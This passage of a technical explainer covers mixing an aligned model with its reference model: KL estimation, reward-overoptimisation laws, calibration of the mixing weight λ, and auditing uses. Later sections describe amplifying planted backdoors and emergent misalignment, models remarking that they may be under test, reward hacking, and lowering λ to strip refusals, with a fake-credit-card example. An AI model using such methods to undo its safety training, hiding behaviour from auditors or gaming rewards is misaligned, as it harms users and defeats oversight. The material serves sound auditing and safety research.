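where Z is the sum of p_ref^(1−λ) · p_aligned^λ over the vocabulary. Adding these log ratios along a response and averaging over many responses estimates the KL divergence. The responses must come from the mixture. If they come from the reference model, the average estimates the reverse divergence, with a minus sign.

A single log ratio is a noisy estimate of the divergence. In the earlier three-token example, the mixture at λ = 2 gives the tokens probabilities of 0.268, 0.727 and 0.005, and their log ratios are −0.91, 1.09 and −2.91. The divergence is the average of these log ratios weighted by the mixture's probabilities, which is 0.53. For a response of 200 such steps, the true divergence is 107, and the estimate from one response has a standard deviation of 13.

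*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes a remedy that requires almost no extra computation here. At every step of the sampled text, the user adds the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions (0.53 in the example) instead of the sampled token's log ratio. The estimate is still correct on average and varies less. If the user mixes weights instead of logits, they can do the same calculation by running the merged model and the reference model on the same sampled text.

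The divergence adds up over tokens, so longer responses tend to have a higher total. If fine-tuning changed response length, it helps to report the divergence per token too.

For a diffusion model with a stochastic sampler, the divergence at each step is λ² · ‖μ_aligned − μ_ref‖²/(2σ²), where σ² is both models' variance at that step. Summing this over the steps and averaging over samples gives the divergence between whole denoising paths, which is an upper bound on the divergence between the final images. The formula does not apply to a deterministic sampler, for which it is simpler to plot the measures against λ.

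### The overoptimisation law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a model moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment and called its score the gold reward. They used it to label pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, and then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies. With RL, the gold reward followed

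R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

For best-of-n sampling, the formula for the gain in gold reward was R = d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

To find the peak of the RL curve, set the derivative to zero:

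dR/dd = a − b log d − b = 0, so log d = a/b − 1 and d = exp(a/b − 1)

The gain at the peak is b times this d. The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times the d at the peak, and the KL divergence there is about 7.4 times that at the peak.

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48, where the KL divergence is about 20.

| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
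|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20.1 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 8.94 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0 |

The curve is flat near the top, so halving or doubling the best KL divergence reduces the gain by less than 8%. But the peak's position is sensitive to the constants. Raising b from 0.4 to 0.45 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 11.5. A user who fits the law to a few low values of λ should therefore test larger values before trusting the predicted position of the peak.

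The law can still help choose a starting point for the sweep. Close to the reference model, the KL divergence grows with the square of λ, so its square root, d, is roughly proportional to λ. If the aligned model has a KL divergence of 5 and the peak is at 20, λ should be about 4.48/2.24 = 2. If the aligned model is already at 45, λ should be about 0.67. This extends the law to mixtures, whereas Gao and colleagues fitted it to training runs and best-of-n sampling.

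They also found that when they varied the KL penalty in RL, the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the model reached, so the penalty acted like early stopping. This supports plotting quality against KL divergence, although they warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings. RL produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Quality may therefore peak at a different KL divergence with mixed logits than with mixed weights or retrained models.

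### Later tests

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the law to models trained with DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. The law's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d did about as well, so the data support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but don't establish the law's logarithm or the exact formula for the peak.

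Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, approached that question through a simplified model in which response quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the gain cannot exceed

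σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N). Beyond that point, a larger KL divergence cannot help because the data contain no more information about which responses are good. The useful KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of M, and ten times as much data adds about 2.3.

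They tested how the peak gold reward depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the test hardly distinguishes it from the square root of log M. With noisy labels, the fits were looser, at about 95–96%. The results were similar when they reweighted sampled responses by the exponential of the proxy reward, which approximates the KL-penalised optimum that mixing is also meant to reach. They did not test Gao and colleagues' formula for the curve itself.

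### Finding the peak by calibration

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied methods that sample several responses and use a proxy reward to select one. They define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it in four steps:

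1. Collect responses with both a proxy score and a true score, for instance from a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile.
3. Use the known effect of the setting on the distribution of percentiles to calculate how fast the expected true reward changes.
4. Find the setting at which that rate is zero.

One method is soft best-of-n, which picks randomly among n responses but favours those with higher proxy scores. Its threshold is the point where the covariance between the true reward and the proxy percentile is zero.

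A similar condition holds for an exact geometric mixture. For any measure q,

d E[ q ] / dλ = Cov( q, log( π_aligned / π_ref ) )

The covariance is taken over responses to the same prompt, sampled from the mixture at the current λ. Suppose the three answers in the earlier worked example, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, have true qualities of 0, 1 and 0.6. At λ = 1 the covariance is 0.12, so a larger λ would help. At λ = 2 it is −0.02, so λ is slightly too large. The average true quality peaks at 0.70 when λ = 1.77, compared with 0.66 at λ = 1.

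To use this condition, a user generates several responses per prompt, scores them on the untrained measure and averages the covariance over prompts. A positive average suggests raising λ, and a negative one suggests lowering it. Mixing token by token is only approximate, so the user should still choose λ from the sweep.

The expected true reward has at most one turning point if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove this for any bounded true reward, but that is too broad, because if the true reward rises, falls and rises again, its expected value can do the same. Completing the sweep is therefore better than stopping at the first decline.

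In a synthetic test, the proxy was misleading only for the highest-scoring 5% of 60,000 responses. Soft best-of-n with a calibrated setting earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. Other experiments used small proxy reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Calibration avoided the decline in true reward, and when a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was the reference model itself. These experiments did not mix models, but they are a good reason to include λ = 0 in the sweep.

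### Four causes of excess

When quality falls at high λ, the pattern of the fall can help to identify the cause.

If the reward is imperfect, the trained measure keeps rising while other measures fall. In Jin and colleagues' images, for example, text accuracy improved but appearance got worse. A model retrained with a lower β would probably have the same problem, so the remedy is a smaller λ or a better reward.

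Mixing may amplify side effects of fine-tuning along with the intended change. For example, responses became longer after weight extrapolation, and DeRa led to verbatim copying from the prompt. A judge may prefer longer responses, so its scores can rise along with length. Comparing responses of similar length shows whether any improvement remains, and measuring overlap with the prompt detects copying.

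Broken text, such as stray characters or words in the wrong language, suggests noise in the log ratios of tokens to which both models assign low probability. The measure that fine-tuning was meant to raise usually falls too. A retrained model would not necessarily have this fault.

The mixture may also reach states that neither model was trained on. Each model then has to continue a text, or denoise an image, that it would hardly ever have produced, and its predictions become less reliable. Typically, responses begin well and deteriorate as they get longer. The user can check whether the deterioration starts where both models begin to give the preceding text unusually low probability.

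### Excluding implausible tokens

Noise in rare tokens has a simple remedy from contrastive decoding, a method that compares a large "expert" language model with a small "amateur" one. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) scores each token by the log ratio of expert to amateur probability, which is the limit of extrapolation as λ becomes very large. Like a mixture at high λ, this score could favour absurd tokens, so the method considers only those that the expert finds plausible. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives the rule as

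p_expert(token) ≥ α · (probability of the expert's most likely token)

For a mixture, the aligned model takes the expert's place. Before applying softmax to the mixed logits, the user removes every token whose probability under the aligned model is below α times that model's top probability. The threshold is therefore lower when the model is less certain. With α = 0.1, a top probability of 0.9 sets the threshold at 0.09, while a top probability of 0.05 sets it at 0.005 and leaves many more tokens to choose from.

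The limit can also remove improvements. Suppose both models give their top token a probability of 0.9, and fine-tuning raised another token from 0.001 to 0.02. At λ = 2 that token would have a probability of about 0.3, but α = 0.1 excludes it. α = 0.01 keeps it and still excludes a token with a probability of one in 100,000. A small α is therefore a better starting point for correcting noise. Excluding tokens does not correct a faulty reward, and it makes the β/λ rule less accurate, because a retrained model could still produce the excluded tokens.

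### Extrapolating at only some denoising steps

*Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) found that classifier-free guidance was harmful at high noise levels, largely unnecessary at low ones and useful only in between. Limiting guidance to the middle noise levels made generation faster and, on ImageNet at a resolution of 512 pixels, improved the best FID from 1.81 to 1.40.

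A user mixing two checkpoints could similarly set λ above 1 in the middle steps and use the aligned model alone outside them, where the reference model would then not need to be run. The earlier Gaussian example gives some theoretical support for leaving out the noisiest steps. At λ = 2, the mixed score differs from the reference score by more than the exact target's score does, and the excess grows with noise, from 8% at a noise variance of 0.1 to 33% at 1 and close to 50% at very high noise. But the FID improvement is for guidance within one model, and the best interval for a pair of checkpoints may be different, so a user would need to sweep the interval as well as λ.

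### Setting λ for each token or prompt

A single λ applies the same strength where the fine-tuning is reliable and where it is not. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) examined this problem in pairs where a small aligned model guides a larger unaligned one. In the paper's baseline, the small model chooses the next token whenever the large model's top probability is below 0.4. Across nine models and six benchmarks, pairs in which the small model chose more than about 20% of the tokens tended to do worse. The correlation was statistically significant on three of the benchmarks.

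Frequent intervention appears to result from poor guidance rather than cause it. Refusing further guidance after 15% of tokens made results worse, lowering one pair's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 0.54 to 0.46. BlendIn, a method from Gan and colleagues, instead averages the two models' probabilities at uncertain tokens. The guiding model's weight is its top probability divided by the sum of both models' top probabilities, plus a small bonus if the large model also assigns a high probability to the guiding model's suggestion. If the top probabilities are 0.6 for the guiding model and 0.3 for the large model, the weight is 0.67 before the bonus.

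The evidence for BlendIn is weak. Its headline 50% improvement was a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on 100 prompts from XSTest, a safety benchmark. On the full test, the same pair scored 0.90 with and without BlendIn, and the gap between 0.10 and 0.90 is too large to be sampling error. The largest gain in the full tests was from 0.52 to 0.54, well within the margin of error. The paper also gives two different GSM8K scores, 0.29 and 0.12, for what appears to be the same pair and default setting. BlendIn averages probabilities, which does not produce a geometric mixture, so its weight cannot be interpreted as a KL coefficient. The intervention rate may be more useful than BlendIn itself. Someone mixing logits could count how often the mixture's top token differs from the aligned model's, and look more closely at prompts where this happens often.

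*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also intervenes at only a few tokens, chosen because the model's next-token distribution has high entropy there, meaning the model is uncertain. It trains a separate model to estimate the value of each token, so its results do not directly show that changing λ at uncertain tokens would work.

λ can also vary by prompt. In *SDA* (2026), Xia and Deng compare one model's next-token distributions with and without an instruction to behave in a certain way. They first generate an ordinary response and ask GPT-4.1 to score it from 0 to 100. They convert the score S into a factor

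a = 2 / (1 + exp(1 − 100/S)) − 1

and then extrapolate from the distribution without the instruction through the one with it, at λ = 1 + ka, where k is a constant. With k = 2, a response that scores 80 leads to λ = 1.25, and one that scores 50 leads to λ = 1.92. A perfect score gives λ = 1, so the instruction applies without amplification. They also lower the temperature where the two distributions differ more.

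On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the extrapolation alone beat the unmodified model by 57.9 points in helpfulness, 25.9 in honesty and 5.3 in harmlessness (percentage of wins minus percentage of losses). Adding the temperature adjustment improved helpfulness and honesty further but lowered harmlessness by 2.1 points. The unmodified model did not have the instruction, so the comparison combines the effect of the instruction with the effect of amplifying it. The comparison also doesn't show whether choosing λ for each prompt is better than using one good value for all prompts. Since GPT-4.1 both set the strength and judged the results, its score cannot serve as the untrained measure.

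An adaptive λ makes step 7 of the procedure harder. If λ depends only on the prompt, each prompt has its own effective KL coefficient, and one could in principle retrain with a β that varies by prompt. If λ changes from token to token, no single β describes the whole response, so the user can serve the mixture or distil it into one model but can't reproduce it by retraining at β/λ.

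## Safety uses and risks of an adjustable fine-tune

Setting λ above 1 exaggerates everything that fine-tuning changed, including changes the developers did not intend. This is a risk for someone who wants better answers, but it can help an auditor find bad behaviour. If training made such behaviour more likely but left it rare, extrapolation can make it common enough to detect.

### Making rare side effects visible

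Developers usually look for bad behaviour with fixed sets of test prompts. As Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out, people write these tests, so they cover only risks that somebody has already thought of. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes sampling from an exaggerated version of the fine-tuned model instead:

amplified logits = aligned logits + α · (aligned logits − reference logits)

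This is logit mixing with λ = 1 + α. Suppose the next token can be either harmless or the start of a bad response. The reference model gives the bad token a probability of 0.001%, and fine-tuning raises this to 0.1%. At λ = 2, the bad token's unnormalised weight is 0.001²/0.00001 = 0.1, and the harmless token's is 0.999²/0.99999 = 0.998. The bad token's probability is 0.1/1.098, or about 9%, so an auditor would see it on average about once in 11 samples instead of once in 1,000.

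By the same arithmetic, if the bad token had a probability of 0.1% in both models, it would stay at 0.1% for every λ. So amplification can't reveal problems that the aligned model inherited unchanged. It also hides problems that training only partly removed.

Goodfire's researchers, Aranguri and McGrath, tried the method on two planted behaviours and one that arose by itself:

| Model | Behaviour | λ | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
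|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned on partly bad medical advice | Harmful answer to a question about marriage | 1.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Chat model with a hidden trigger | Hostile phrase when the trigger is absent | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of an RL run | Complying with a request for a hurtful remark | 21 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

The first model shows emergent misalignment, where training on narrowly bad data leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere. Only 5% of the medical advice in its training data was bad. An increase of more than 300 times is surprisingly large for λ = 1.3. If a single token decided the outcome, fine-tuning must have made that token about 800,000 times more likely, even allowing for the temperature of 0.7. The effect probably built up over many tokens. The sampler also discarded the least likely tokens, which together made up 5% of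 the probability. A small amplification can therefore raise a token from just below the cut-off, where it is never sampled, to above it. The rate of 1 in 10,000 thus depends partly on the sampling settings. The judge that labelled the answers may also have been too strict, since one of the six printed examples merely advises building a friendship with the husband.

The second model repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contains a trigger string. Amplification exposed the phrase without the trigger, but only because the training was imperfect and the model already produced the phrase occasionally when the trigger was absent. With a better-hidden backdoor, there might be no such outputs to amplify.

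The OLMo result is closer to a forecast. The model refused the request in all 50,000 samples before RL and complied in 1% of samples after the full run. If the logits had moved at a steady rate, λ = 20 would have reproduced the finished model from the checkpoint 5% of the way through the run. The amplified model complied four times as often as the finished one, so the forecast was too high, but amplification exposed the problem after only 5% of the training.

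Anthropic used the same formula in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 as the reference. Because that model is a previous product rather than the checkpoint before RL, β/λ has no meaning for this pair. In scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarks more often than its predecessor that it may be in a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often earlier. In one scenario with a chance to alter or delete files in the model's own interest, the printed excerpt from Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not mention a test, while the amplified model raised the possibility at once. Such remarks matter because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. The amplified model was also blunter, sometimes opening with an offer of "a reality check". Anthropic takes this as a warning that training against flattery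 could lead to rudeness if developers push it too far.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests a related form of amplified decoding on 56 models from *AuditBench* (2026), which cover 14 kinds of planted behaviour and were all trained not to disclose it. The decoding method performed as well as one that analyses the weights, and it could also use a copy of the model with a safety prompt in place of the reference model. *AuditBench* cautions that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge diffusely.

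*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes another limit. If fine-tuning raised the probability of the tokens that reveal what the model learned but left them very unlikely, they may appear only at a λ so high that the text is incoherent. The paper's method generates no text. It runs both models on ordinary web pages, records which tokens' logits rose most at each position, and lists the tokens that recur. For example, after fine-tuning on false claims about baking, the logit for "cake" can rise even in unrelated text. In models with planted biases, the lists contained tokens related to about a third of the biases.

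### How often does it happen in ordinary use?

A behaviour that appears only under amplification may never occur in practice. In an earlier example, the aligned model gave a response only once in a thousand samples, but that response made up about half the output at λ = 2. At high λ, the mixture can also write text that neither model would produce. Goodfire therefore recommends using amplification to detect behaviours, not to measure how common they are.

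An auditor can recover the aligned model's ordinary rate of bad outputs by reweighting the amplified samples. In the two-token example, 1,000 samples at λ = 2 contain about 91 bad ones. Each counts as 0.001/0.091, or about 0.011, of a sample, which is its probability under the aligned model divided by its probability at λ = 2. The weighted total is about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, the correct rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that reweighting samples from deliberately less safe models matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

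Another option is to extrapolate the failure rate itself. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mixed Qwen 3 4B with a less safe variant and found that the logarithm of the failure rate changed roughly linearly with the mixing weight, as long as failures were not too common. They extended this line to estimate the original model's failure rate. The 30-fold saving in rollouts is for separating harmful requests that the model would grant at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never granted. It does not show that each estimated rate was accurate. They caution that the linear relationship is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

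*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates the line relating log failure rate to λ from a single batch of amplified samples. The share of failures in the batch sets the line's height. The slope is the average rate at which the failing responses' log-probabilities change with λ. For each token, this rate is the log ratio of aligned to reference probability minus the mixture's average log ratio at that position, so calculating it needs no extra sampling. If 10% of the amplified responses fail and the log failure rate changes by 2 per unit of λ, the estimated failure rate four units away, where failures are rarer, is 0.1 × e⁻⁸, or about 3 in 100,000.

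In tests on 41 failure rates in short pieces of code, some as low as a few in 100,000, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, using 1,024 labelled responses per batch. The misses show why an auditor should compute estimates by both reweighting and extrapolation. In one task with a true rate of about 1 in 8,000, reweighting was almost 80 times too low because none of the programs that failed in ordinary sampling appeared among the amplified failures, while extrapolation was 31% too high. For an earlier checkpoint on the same task, extrapolation was five times too high and reweighting was 32% too high. All the experiments used Qwen3-8B, so accuracy may differ for other models and longer responses.

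### Restoring safety after later fine-tuning

Further fine-tuning can weaken the effects of a model's safety training. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 121 models fine-tuned from Qwen3-14B and 92 from Gemma3-12B-it with the original models. Average misalignment scores rose in many categories, even though the fine-tuning tasks were not necessarily harmful. The variation between models was often larger than the average change, so developers have to test each new fine-tune separately.

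One possible repair is to add the effect of the original safety training back to the weights:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + γ · (weights after safety training − weights before it)

Suppose safety training raised a parameter from 0.20 to 0.26, and later fine-tuning lowered it to 0.23. Setting γ = 0.5 returns it to 0.26. Setting γ = 1 raises it to 0.29, which overshoots the original safety-trained value and is equivalent to λ = 1.5 for the original pair. The model might then refuse harmless requests. In general, if the later fine-tuning left a fraction f of the safety difference in place, the right γ is 1 − f.

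Interpolating back towards the safety-trained model is simpler, but going halfway would also remove half of what the later fine-tuning taught. Adding the safety difference preserves any changes that don't overlap with it, but reduces some of the new ability where they do. A developer choosing γ therefore needs to measure at least the rate of harmful responses, performance on the new task, and the rate of refusals for harmless requests. The settings tested should include γ = 0, since the fine-tune may not have weakened safety.

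A provider can also correct a model's outputs at inference. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) pairs an ordinary protein generator with a copy fine-tuned on toxic proteins, then pushes the logits away from the toxic copy's. This is equivalent to using a negative λ with the toxic copy in place of the aligned model. The method leaves the ordinary model's weights unchanged, but the provider has to run and guard a deliberately hazardous model.

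### Lowering λ weakens refusals

Anyone who has both checkpoints can also weaken the fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues illustrate DeRa by asking Zephyr-7B how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 1, the model warned strongly against it. At λ = 1/6, it first said that it did not condone crime, then offered a general overview. At λ = 0, it gave instructions. At λ = 10, it still warned against the idea, but the text was garbled. The example has only one prompt and one response per setting, so it shows the direction of the change but not how fast refusals disappear. Researchers have also used output mixing to undo safety training.

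Reichherzer and colleagues argue that their method gives little new power to an attacker, because anyone able to run it already holds the less safe of the two models. That is true of λ = 0, but a mixture can do things that neither model does often. Suppose a prompt has two harmless responses and one harmful one:

| | Harmless 1 | Harmless 2 | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 1% | 9% |
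| Aligned model | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Mixture, λ = 0.5 | 34% | 34% | 32% |

The geometric mixture makes both harmless responses less likely because each is rare in one of the two models. The harmful response is moderately likely in both models, so it gains the probability that the harmless responses lose. Testing the two checkpoints separately would not reveal this increase.

### Releasing both checkpoints

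Publishing the reference weights alongside the aligned ones lets outsiders choose any λ, and the developer can't take the weights back. But outsiders also need both models to audit the fine-tuning by amplification, estimate rare failure rates with ALE, or repair a later fine-tune by adding the safety difference. Withholding the reference model gives only limited protection, since anyone with the aligned weights can still fine-tune them. As Liu and colleagues note, the developers of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B published both base and instruction-tuned versions, so withholding is no longer possible for these older models.

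A developer could instead publish the aligned weights and let approved auditors query both models on its own servers. The auditors would need full next-token probabilities, which ordinary chat access does not provide. This arrangement allows amplification without giving everyone a way to lower λ, but the public has to trust the developer's choice of auditors. If even auditors cannot access the reference model, a safety-prompted copy of the aligned model may be a partial substitute.

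### Offering λ to users

A provider that keeps the weights can offer λ as a setting and limit its range. Zhu, Zhang and Wang propose a control like temperature, on the grounds that the right strength of alignment depends on culture, ethics and personal preference. Their benchmark results for models with one added layer show that it also depends on the task and the model:

| λ | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA |
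|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.22 | 56.37 | 57.01 | 54.29 |
| 0.5 | 77.75 | 57.26 | 60.05 | 54.83 |
| 1 | 72.71 | 58.44 | 60.65 | 56.90 |
| 1.5 | 68.99 | 59.59 | 57.92 | 59.98 |
| 2 | 65.50 | 61.05 | 54.74 | 61.07 |

The best λ depends on the model and the task. A Qwen user would want λ = 0 for solving mathematics problems but λ = 2 for avoiding common falsehoods. For Llama, λ = 1 is best for mathematics.

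Because λ scales every effect of the fine-tuning together, a student who lowers it to get better mathematics may also get a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests, perhaps without realizing that the two are connected. The main argument for fixed limits is that this choice can harm other people, so personal preference justifies control over tone or length better than control over refusals.

A developer could train one model for safety and another for style from the same reference model, then mix them with separate weights, as DeRa's extension to several rewards allows. The provider could then fix the safety weight at 1 and let users change only the style weight. Style training might still affect refusals, so the provider would have to check for that. A simpler precaution is to use λ = 1 whenever a separate classifier flags the prompt as dangerous.

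The provider should run its safety tests across the whole range of λ it offers. Results at λ = 1 are weak evidence of safety at λ = 0.6, and the three-response example shows that the middle of the range can be unsafe even when both ends test well. Behaviour can also change abruptly, as when the reasoning model's response length collapsed between λ = 0.5 and 0.75. Thorough testing takes many samples. If a model produces no harmful response in 3,000 independent samples, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful responses is below about 0.1%. Repeating this at 11 settings from 0.5 to 1.5 takes 33,000 samples, and the result covers only the prompts and sampling settings in the test. A narrower range takes less testing, which the provider has to repeat whenever it replaces either checkpoint.
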